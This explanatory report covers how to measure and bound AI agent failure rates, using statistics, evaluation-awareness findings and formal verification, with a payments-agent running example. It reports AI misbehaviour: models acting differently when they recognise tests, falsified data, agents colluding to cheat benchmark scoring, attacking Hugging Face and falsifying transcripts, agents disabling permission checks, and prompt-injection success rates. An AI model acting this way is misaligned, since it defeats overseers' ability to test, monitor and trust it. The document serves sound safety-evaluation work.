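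Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of invoices changes, not the right decision for a given invoice. It can't help if the calibration data include no building firms, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance and not depend on the calibration data. Fraudsters who probe the threshold and then send the forgeries that get past it would break this condition.

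A company that can't predict the change might prefer a bound that holds for every distribution close to the old one. A common measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a fixed threshold has an expected loss of at most α under the old distribution, and no case can cost more than 1, then under a new distribution at distance TV the expected loss is at most

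α + TV.

If building firms become a tenth of the work, the distribution moves by at most 0.1, so a failure rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%. The true rate in the example was 2.9%. The bound is much higher because it must also hold if the agent fails on every invoice from the new customers. The bound is nearly useless for rare failures. If the target is one in a million and the distribution may have moved by 0.01, the bound is about 10,000 times the target. The company also has to decide how large a change to allow for, and it can't work that out from its old data.

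The remaining option is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new conditions. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's exact text no longer appeared in what the agent read. A simpler defence, with its threshold set on the old attacks to limit failures to 2%, failed on 4.8% of destination fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Their own method, after recalibration, failed on only 0.04%, but its detector was now nearly uninformative, and the method blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

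Some methods recalibrate continuously, including the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which controls the long-run average loss without assumptions about the distribution. This guarantee suits frequent small losses, but it does little for a company if a single payment could bankrupt it in the first week.

### Generalisation bounds

Calibration requires cases that the company hasn't used to train the system. If the company has only a few hundred labelled invoices, it may want to train on all of them, but a system can do well on its training cases by memorising them. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the error on new cases, calculated from the error on the training cases and the complexity of what the system learned.

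The simplest version starts with a list of K candidate systems, written down before anybody sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of training cases. Choosing from a longer list gives more chances to find a candidate that fits the training cases by luck, so the penalty grows with K. If b bits are enough to describe any candidate, K is 2ᵇ and ln K is about 0.69b. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") refine this idea. Before seeing the data, the researchers give each candidate a probability, usually higher for simpler ones. A candidate that started with a low probability then pays a larger penalty.

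A bound is vacuous if it only limits the error to something trivial, such as "at most 100%" (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025). Bounds for neural networks were usually vacuous because describing billions of parameters takes so many bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by heavily compressing the models, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended such bounds to models with 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derived bounds that get tighter as models grow. The bounds in the last three papers apply to how well a model predicts text, not to how often an agent does harm.

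In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner applied the idea to AI judges that decide whether another model's answers are safe. They began with existing judges and trained only a small adjustment to each. The original judge adds nothing to the penalty if its makers built it without using the new training cases. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment took just 80 bits.

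With δ = 5%, the simple formula adds a penalty of 19 percentage points for 80 bits and 792 training cases, or one point with 300,000 cases. A standard adjustment takes at least 800,000 bits, so its penalty is at least 96 points even with 300,000 cases. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula, but their standard adjustments still gave vacuous bounds every time. With about 300,000 cases, their lowest bound on the error rate was 16.9%, for a judge that made errors on 16.2% of test cases. With 792 cases, one judge had a bound of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%.

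The first of these bounds is very tight, but the judge it covers gets roughly one answer in six wrong. An ordinary test can also give a limit that is as tight or tighter. On the two smallest datasets, holding out about 10% of the training cases for testing was enough to give a tighter limit than the PAC-Bayes bound.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error on tasks a computer can check. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. To get bounds this tight, they compressed what the model had learned by a factor of nearly 15,000, which reduced its performance by between 3% and 16%. They note that much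 larger models might lose more performance under such compression.

### What carries over to a new model

Like any bound on an agent's failure rate, these results describe one model under one set of conditions. If either changes, the method determines what the company has to redo.

| Result | If the company replaces the agent's model | If the kinds of invoice change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust estimate of average loss | Collect the new agent's losses and estimate again | Collect losses on the new invoices and estimate again |
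| Conformal threshold | Run the new agent on the calibration invoices and set a new threshold | Reweight the old cases if they include every new kind, or label new ones |
| PAC-Bayes bound for a judge that checks the agent | Label a sample of the new agent's actions and recompute | Label a sample from the new conditions and recompute |

The labelled invoices are probably the most reusable part. Whether a manager authorised a payment doesn't depend on which agent handled it, so the same labels apply to a new agent. But a label such as "this agent's explanation was misleading" describes the old agent's behaviour, so somebody has to judge the new agent's explanations afresh. Even changing the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, requires recomputing Lamb and colleagues' bound.

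Prinster and colleagues use an agent that a company already considers safe to limit the risk of deploying a new one. From the old agent's data, they calculate how far the new agent may depart from the old one's behaviour while keeping the expected loss within a chosen limit. The company can then use the new agent from the first day, though it may get only part of the improvement at first.

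## What makes frontier AI systems hard to measure?

Most of these methods start from records of how an agent behaved in tests, but the payments company wants to know how it will behave in use. A frontier system's behavior in use can differ from its behavior in tests in ways that a larger sample of tests does little to correct.

### Systems that recognise a test

A failure rate measured in a test carries over to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees and letting its new model, Astra, take over at the last step. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations. In more artificial tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the figure for Astra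 was 41.1%, and 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting.

These figures leave out anything a model notices but doesn't write down. OpenAI also asked models to control their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with as much control as Astra might recognise a test without mentioning it.

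Anthropic therefore looks for signs of test awareness in the network's internal state. It found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company says little about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

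Suppose the payment agent recognises half of its tests and makes no unauthorised payments in those, but makes them in 1% of all other tasks, including real ones. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.5%. A thousand tests would give the company a rough estimate of 0.5% and a million a very precise one, but the agent would still fail on 1% of real tasks.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. Apollo nevertheless thinks that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised tests and the evaluation was short.

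A system might also refrain from misbehaving in a test because it expects to fail. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but it warned that more sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Repeating a test would not reveal this tendency if sabotage looked unlikely to succeed each time.

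One partial remedy is to change what the model is likely to believe about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. The 34% also comes from a test, so the rate in real use may be different.

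Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, makes tests harder to recognise. OpenAI showed an AI judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. Astra had 53% fewer serious incidents than Sol in the replayed tasks, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. The comparison between the two models therefore seems more reliable than either model's absolute incident rate.

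Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that real people were involved. A model that thinks nothing is real may act more recklessly than usual, so recognising a test can make its measured failure rate too high as well as too low.

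### Failures that spread

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems.

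Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a failure rate of 58%, but this leaves out the agents that never found the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the rate was 3.5%. Neither figure is a good forecast for the next experiment, because the agents influenced one another. At first, only about 20% of those on the board took part in the attack. Then one agent made a discovery that the others could use, and participation rose to over 90%. The agents were also similar from the start. About 95% of those involved were copies of one model, and many looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

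By the formula for effective sample size, 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten independent trials. METR did not measure the correlation, and it may have been higher than 0.1. Suppose the crucial discovery happens in half of many repetitions of the experiment, and that 90% of agents join the attack when it happens and 20% when it doesn't. On average, 55% of agents join, and the correlation between two agents in the same repetition is 0.35²/(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.5. The 1,200 agents would then provide as much information as two independent ones.

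Tests can easily miss linked failures. Suppose the payment agent handles a million tasks a day and makes one unauthorised payment a day on average. If the failures are independent, a 30-day trial will almost certainly include some. But the same average could come from 1,000 unauthorised payments on one day in every 1,000, whenever one copy of the agent finds a gap in the approval check and shares it with the others. The trial would then have a 97% chance of including no failures. After a clean trial, the company would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below one in 10 million, a tenth of the true figure.

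The company also needs accurate records to count failures. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small, obvious tests of the method, but METR might have missed subtler ones. It had far too much text to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

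Evaluators can treat a group of agents as one trial and repeat the experiment with new groups, but this is expensive when each group contains thousands. OpenAI has started by testing single agents, giving each one access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. This test measures how readily one agent goes along with others, but not what hundreds of agents might do by building on each other's discoveries.

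### Attackers choose the situation

The company could measure its agent's failure rate on a random sample of ordinary invoices. But a fraudster will search for the invoice most likely to fool the agent, and can keep trying.

In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an agent reads. If every attack had the same chance of succeeding, an attacker would need only about 330 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 attacks from its earlier contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

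An average attack success rate of 8.5% could mean that an attack has an 8.5% chance of succeeding in every scenario, or that attacks always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker who learns which scenarios are weak will succeed every time.

Small changes to a situation can greatly change how an AI system behaves, even without an attacker. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked outside software projects. When AISI made it clearer that internet access was not allowed, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Two companies using the same agent could therefore have very different failure rates because one writes clearer instructions.

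Tests built from difficult cases can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. With the default safety instructions, it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. Most of the payments company's invoices are routine, so this rate does not imply that it would see 43,000 unauthorised payments a day.

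For attacks, it is more useful to report a success rate for a stated amount of effort. In some of its tests, OpenAI reports the chance that a model withstands all of n attempts, for increasing n. The payments company could ask for this figure for 1,000 attempts, then block suppliers after a few rejected forgeries so that real fraudsters get far fewer attempts.

### Measurements expire

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November. A payments company that ran a million tasks a day, adopted Fable 5.1 on the first day and upgraded at once would have used it for 69 million tasks over 69 days. If none had failed, the company could have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 23 million, but it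 would have had enough data to do so only on the day it stopped using the model.

The software and instructions around a model also change. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. AISI found that letting agents use more computation changes their measured capability, so a test with a tight limit on computation may miss what an agent can do for a customer who pays for more.

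New evidence can also change an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Developers can run the same tests on old and new models, but they also revise the tests. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, and it updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the first results.

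Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

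Monitoring measures real use, but it counts only the failures the monitor catches. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the payment agent misbehaved at just under that rate per task, the company would still have nearly 100 incidents a day, plus any the monitor missed.

### What outsiders can examine

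Researchers need a model's probabilities to forecast from the riskiest queries, its internal activations for activation steering, and labelled cases from real use for calibration. Outsiders can get the first two from an openly released model, but for Astra or Mythos they depend on the developer.

METR had unusually deep access after the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

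When a company chooses the data, outsiders need a way to check the selection. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't show how common it was. After receiving a broader set, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Outside statisticians could use similar checks elsewhere without seeing all of a company's data.

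Other evaluators have had less time or narrower access. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on only two of those days. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled. AISI has also tested frontier AI companies' internal monitors, and it works with CAISI, its American counterpart. But it describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

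MAISI has apparently not said what its visiting mathematicians will be allowed to examine. Outside organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research, but estimating the model's failure rate may not qualify. Mathematicians who join a company may see much more, but they can no longer check it independently. METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to a model's training. According to the news site The Decoder, this would require deep access and could take weeks or months.

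### Deciding what counts as a failure

METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

OpenAI grades misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received a level 3 flag in 0.063% of the replayed tasks and a level 1 or 2 flag in 13.62%. Its failure rate is therefore about one in 1,600 if only level 3 counts as a failure, or one in seven if levels 1 and 2 count too. OpenAI has also gone from tracking six categories to 11, which makes comparisons with earlier models harder.

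People who know all the facts of a case may still disagree about it. If a manager tells the payment agent to clear the backlog and it pays an invoice above its usual limit, they may disagree about whether that payment was authorised. OpenAI had a similar problem when it used one AI system to monitor whether another had asked for consent. The monitor and the grader sometimes differed on which file operation had needed confirmation.

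Deception is harder to count, because a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker knows it is false. Levine wants precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use to measure what an AI system wants and believes. Without them, evaluators have to count something easier to observe. OpenAI counts how often a model's final report on a coding task is misleading, for instance because the model claims to have run a check that it never ran. Such a count may include honest mistakes, and it leaves out deception earlier in the task.

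A convenient measure can also mislead developers. Levine gives the example of a recommendation system that is meant to benefit its users, but whose designers measure success by how long people stay on the platform. Content that makes people angry or addicted can then score well.

The Hugging Face attack could count as zero, one or about 700 losses of control, depending on the definition. If loss of control means that people can no longer stop a system, there were none, because most of the agents' runs had ended by 13 July and Hugging Face locked out the rest. If it means that agents pursue a goal their operators would have forbidden, there was one, or about 700 if each agent counts separately.

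Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing the definition before they look at the data, asking several people to label the same cases, and publishing how often the labels differ. If the payments company's auditors disagree on one task in 100 about whether a payment was authorised, the company can't establish a failure rate of one in a million, however many tasks it checks.

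## Can anything be proved about how an AI system will behave?

A proof about an AI system can cover inputs that nobody has tested. It is derived from the system's parameters, without running the system, so it holds even if the system can recognise tests. Researchers can already prove things about neural networks, but mostly about small networks or narrow questions. For the payments company, proving something about the software around the agent is more practical.

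### A network with two units

Suppose the company uses a tiny network to compare the amount on an invoice, x₁, with the amount on the order, x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network has two units. Each takes a difference z and computes ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one unit is above zero at a time, so the output is |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the mismatch. The company wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, because another program can't handle larger values.

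The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct, but the true maximum is 1, and the bound is too loose to prove what the company wants. The method adds the two units' highest outputs, but no single invoice can produce both, because one occurs when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and the other when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

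The bound gets looser with each added layer. If a second layer compares two of these mismatches in the same way, the method allows each to be as high as 2, so its bound is 4. Every further layer doubles the bound. After ten layers it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this effect in networks with 256 units per layer. They replaced some of the intermediate bounds in a tighter method with interval bounds. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

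The tighter method, CROWN, uses straight lines to bound each unit's output above and below. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If z is x₁ − x₂, the two units are at most (z + 1)/2 and (−z + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because z cancels. CROWN traces such lines back through every layer to the original inputs, so quantities that depend on the same input can cancel.

In most networks the lines leave some slack too, so verifiers split the problem into cases. In the example, if z is positive, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If z is negative, the first is 0 and the second is at most 1. Either way, the maximum is 1. This method, called branch and bound, will eventually settle any question about a ReLU network, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Good verifiers save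 time by using bounds to rule out many cases at once.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

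The largest network classifies images, and the verifiers had to determine whether small changes to an image could alter the network's answer. Some problems allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to the whole image. Formal methods for networks of this size date back to at least 2023, when ARIA's paper on mathematics for safe AI mentioned them for systems with more than 100 million parameters.

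Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The designers of the competition's two image-classifying transformers deliberately kept them small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They get about 60% of images right. The problems allow each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

Verifiers do well on problems within their reach. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, settled 3,108.

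Some of the problems involve a family of 45 networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write a rule for a whole range of flight conditions. A range of sentences is much harder to describe. In the competition's language problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the point. Researchers reword a sentence several ways and draw a box around the resulting points. A verifier can then prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and another rewording may fall outside the box.

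Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another program did so 94 times. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the order of the additions. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

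A few researchers have tried to prove results about larger language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They changed the numbers that represent each token, typically by only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so their results don't cover replacing even one word. Their results across several layers also fall short of strict proof because they rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor.

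Larger changes to the input raise a different problem, because the model may not have the property we want to prove. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21% of the time, so no verifier could prove that GPT-2 treats synonyms alike.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Most of these proofs concern small regions around particular inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. Its 151 models are small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to try them all.

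To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually gets most of the attention, and the model copies it to the output. Using this explanation, they built 102 proof strategies, including the three below.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
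| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group numbers well below the largest, and bound parts of the calculation separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy works because the attention layer takes a weighted average. If the model is right on the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third strategy gives an even shorter proof, but it has the same weakness as interval bounds. Because it bounds two parts of the calculation separately, a number they share can take a different value in each. The researchers reduced this error by moving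 most of the shared number's effect into one of the parts. Without this change, the guaranteed accuracy was only 34.9%.

Some strategies did far worse. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network and assumed the worst about every error, they could guarantee the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The actual errors were small, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they would all accumulate in the same direction. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. As one remedy, they suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, has since pursued such estimates.

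A proof strategy can be reused on other models of the same design. Once the researchers had proved that a calculation gives a valid bound for any such model, they could run it on each of the 151 models without a new proof. They also tried the technique on 604 models trained on sequences of other lengths.

Later work has mostly developed the method on limited tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's workings, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns explanations of parts of a transformer into claims that a computer can check over a finite set of inputs. The payment agent, however, reads ordinary text, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. A useful proof would have to cover nearly all of them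 without checking each one, and nobody yet understands a frontier model well enough to do that.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, can discourage attempts to prove how an AI system will behave. Under the theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

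Suppose we had a procedure for deciding whether any program will ever order an unauthorised payment. For any program Q that orders no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, orders an unauthorised payment. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the procedure to find out whether any such Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the procedure we supposed can't exist.

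Rice's theorem still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. For example, a program that only prints "no" will never order a payment. The theorem also allows a checking procedure that sometimes answers "don't know", as many verifiers do. One pass through a neural network always ends after a fixed number of steps, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given length, so in principle one could check them all, but this would take too much computation. An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the case the theorem describes.

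The company has to judge only the program it puts between the agent and the bank, not every possible program, and it can write that program to be easy to check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

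The evidence may be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation. The approach therefore includes quantifying risk as well as proving software correct. It also calls for society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable. Its most demanding requirement is that the world model include every future effect that matters to the specification.

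For the payments company, the world model can be quite small. It says that the bank sends money only when a separate checking program releases a payment, and that only managers can produce a valid digital signature. Suppose the company will tolerate small payments without a signature, but no more than $10,000 of them a day. The checker keeps a running total, D, of the unsigned payments it has released that day. It releases a payment of amount a only if

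- the payment has a valid signature for exactly that amount and recipient, which nobody has used before, or
- D + a ≤ $10,000, in which case the checker adds a to D.

The company can prove by induction that D never exceeds $10,000. At the start of the day, D is zero. Suppose that D is within the limit when a request arrives. If the checker rejects the request or releases a signed payment, D stays the same. If it releases an unsigned payment, the new total is D + a, which it has just checked is within the limit. D is therefore within the limit after every request.

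The proof makes no assumptions about the agent, so as long as the world model is right, the limit holds even if the agent misreads every invoice or tries to steal. But the company can't learn from the proof how often the agent will try to make a bad payment. A checker that blocked every payment would also satisfy the limit, so the company needs ordinary tests to find out whether the agent is useful.

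### ARIA's programme

Dalrymple had already begun to promote these ideas at ARIA, the British funding agency. In the 2023 paper on mathematics for safe AI, Dalrymple set out three beliefs. The first is that future AI could transform or threaten civilisation, so people need a way to certify it. The second is that certification needs mathematical proof, because AI can exploit situations beyond human experience, which makes testing too unreliable. The third is that it will eventually be possible to model the physical and social conditions that people need to flourish, so work on such models should begin now.

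The paper uses the board game Go to illustrate the weakness of testing. A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned a trick that beat AI systems considered stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten a former world champion. Dalrymple conceded that it might be impossible to verify fully general AI. People could still use such AI to find solutions to particular problems and then certify the solutions.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme followed in 2024. It set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that first verifies the AI's proposals. The plan included £18 million to develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed.

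In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple explains in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that most of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. More likely than not, ARIA would have found no team worth funding.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million to tooling in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Researchers are building open-source software that lets large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs, and lets people review them. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's original beliefs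 and full remit carry over to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", the area that absorbed Mathematics for Safe AI in August 2026.

The emphasis has shifted from AI systems themselves to the things they produce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A good firewall would protect a power grid from attackers who use AI without anyone needing to understand the attackers' models, but it would not show how often those models misbehave elsewhere.

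### Objections and replies

A proof about an AI system is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes. Suppose the programmers of the payment checker forget to require that amounts be positive. The agent requests a payment of −$50,000, which the bank ignores, and then one of $60,000. D falls to −$50,000 and then rises to $10,000. The theorem that D never exceeds $10,000 is still true, but D no longer matches the money that left the account, and the company has lost $60,000.

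Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers can use several world models, or a probability distribution over many, and should allow for more possible effects than they expect. Ammann also wants software to monitor whether events still fit the model while the system runs. These precautions are most convincing when the system can affect the world in only a few ways. The company can list every route to its bank account and close all but one, but it can't list everything that might happen after an assistant with access to email and the internet sends a persuasive message.

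Harm is also difficult to specify. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complicated to express in symbols. The rule "every large payment has a manager's signature" is easy to write in symbols, unlike "no payment harms anybody". But the agent could follow the signature rule and still write a misleading summary that persuades a manager to sign.

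Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or working with several specifications at once. That is a good answer for payments, where the company can name the events it wants to prevent, but much less convincing for the 2023 ambition of modelling everything people need to flourish. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

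Proofs may also take too much work. A programme run by DARPA, an American military research agency, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But as Ammann acknowledges, the effort required for proofs has tended to scale badly with the size of the system. Neural networks can take a lot of computing time to verify, even when researchers train them to resist small changes. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 problems about six such image classifiers. The verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

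AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce the work of verifying software, because a small trusted program can check their proofs. They do not help in the same way when a property is false or nobody can state it. The company can avoid far more work by choosing what to verify. The checker's rules fit on a page, so a proof about them may be practical even if a proof about the agent never is.

### Combining proofs

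Engineers would like to prove things about each part of a large system separately. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest rule for combining the results. If one part has property P whenever assumption A is true, and another part guarantees A, then the whole system has property P.

For example, the checker releases large payments only with a valid signature. If only managers can produce valid signatures, a manager must have approved every large payment. The company could ask the team that builds its signing device to prove that only managers can produce them.

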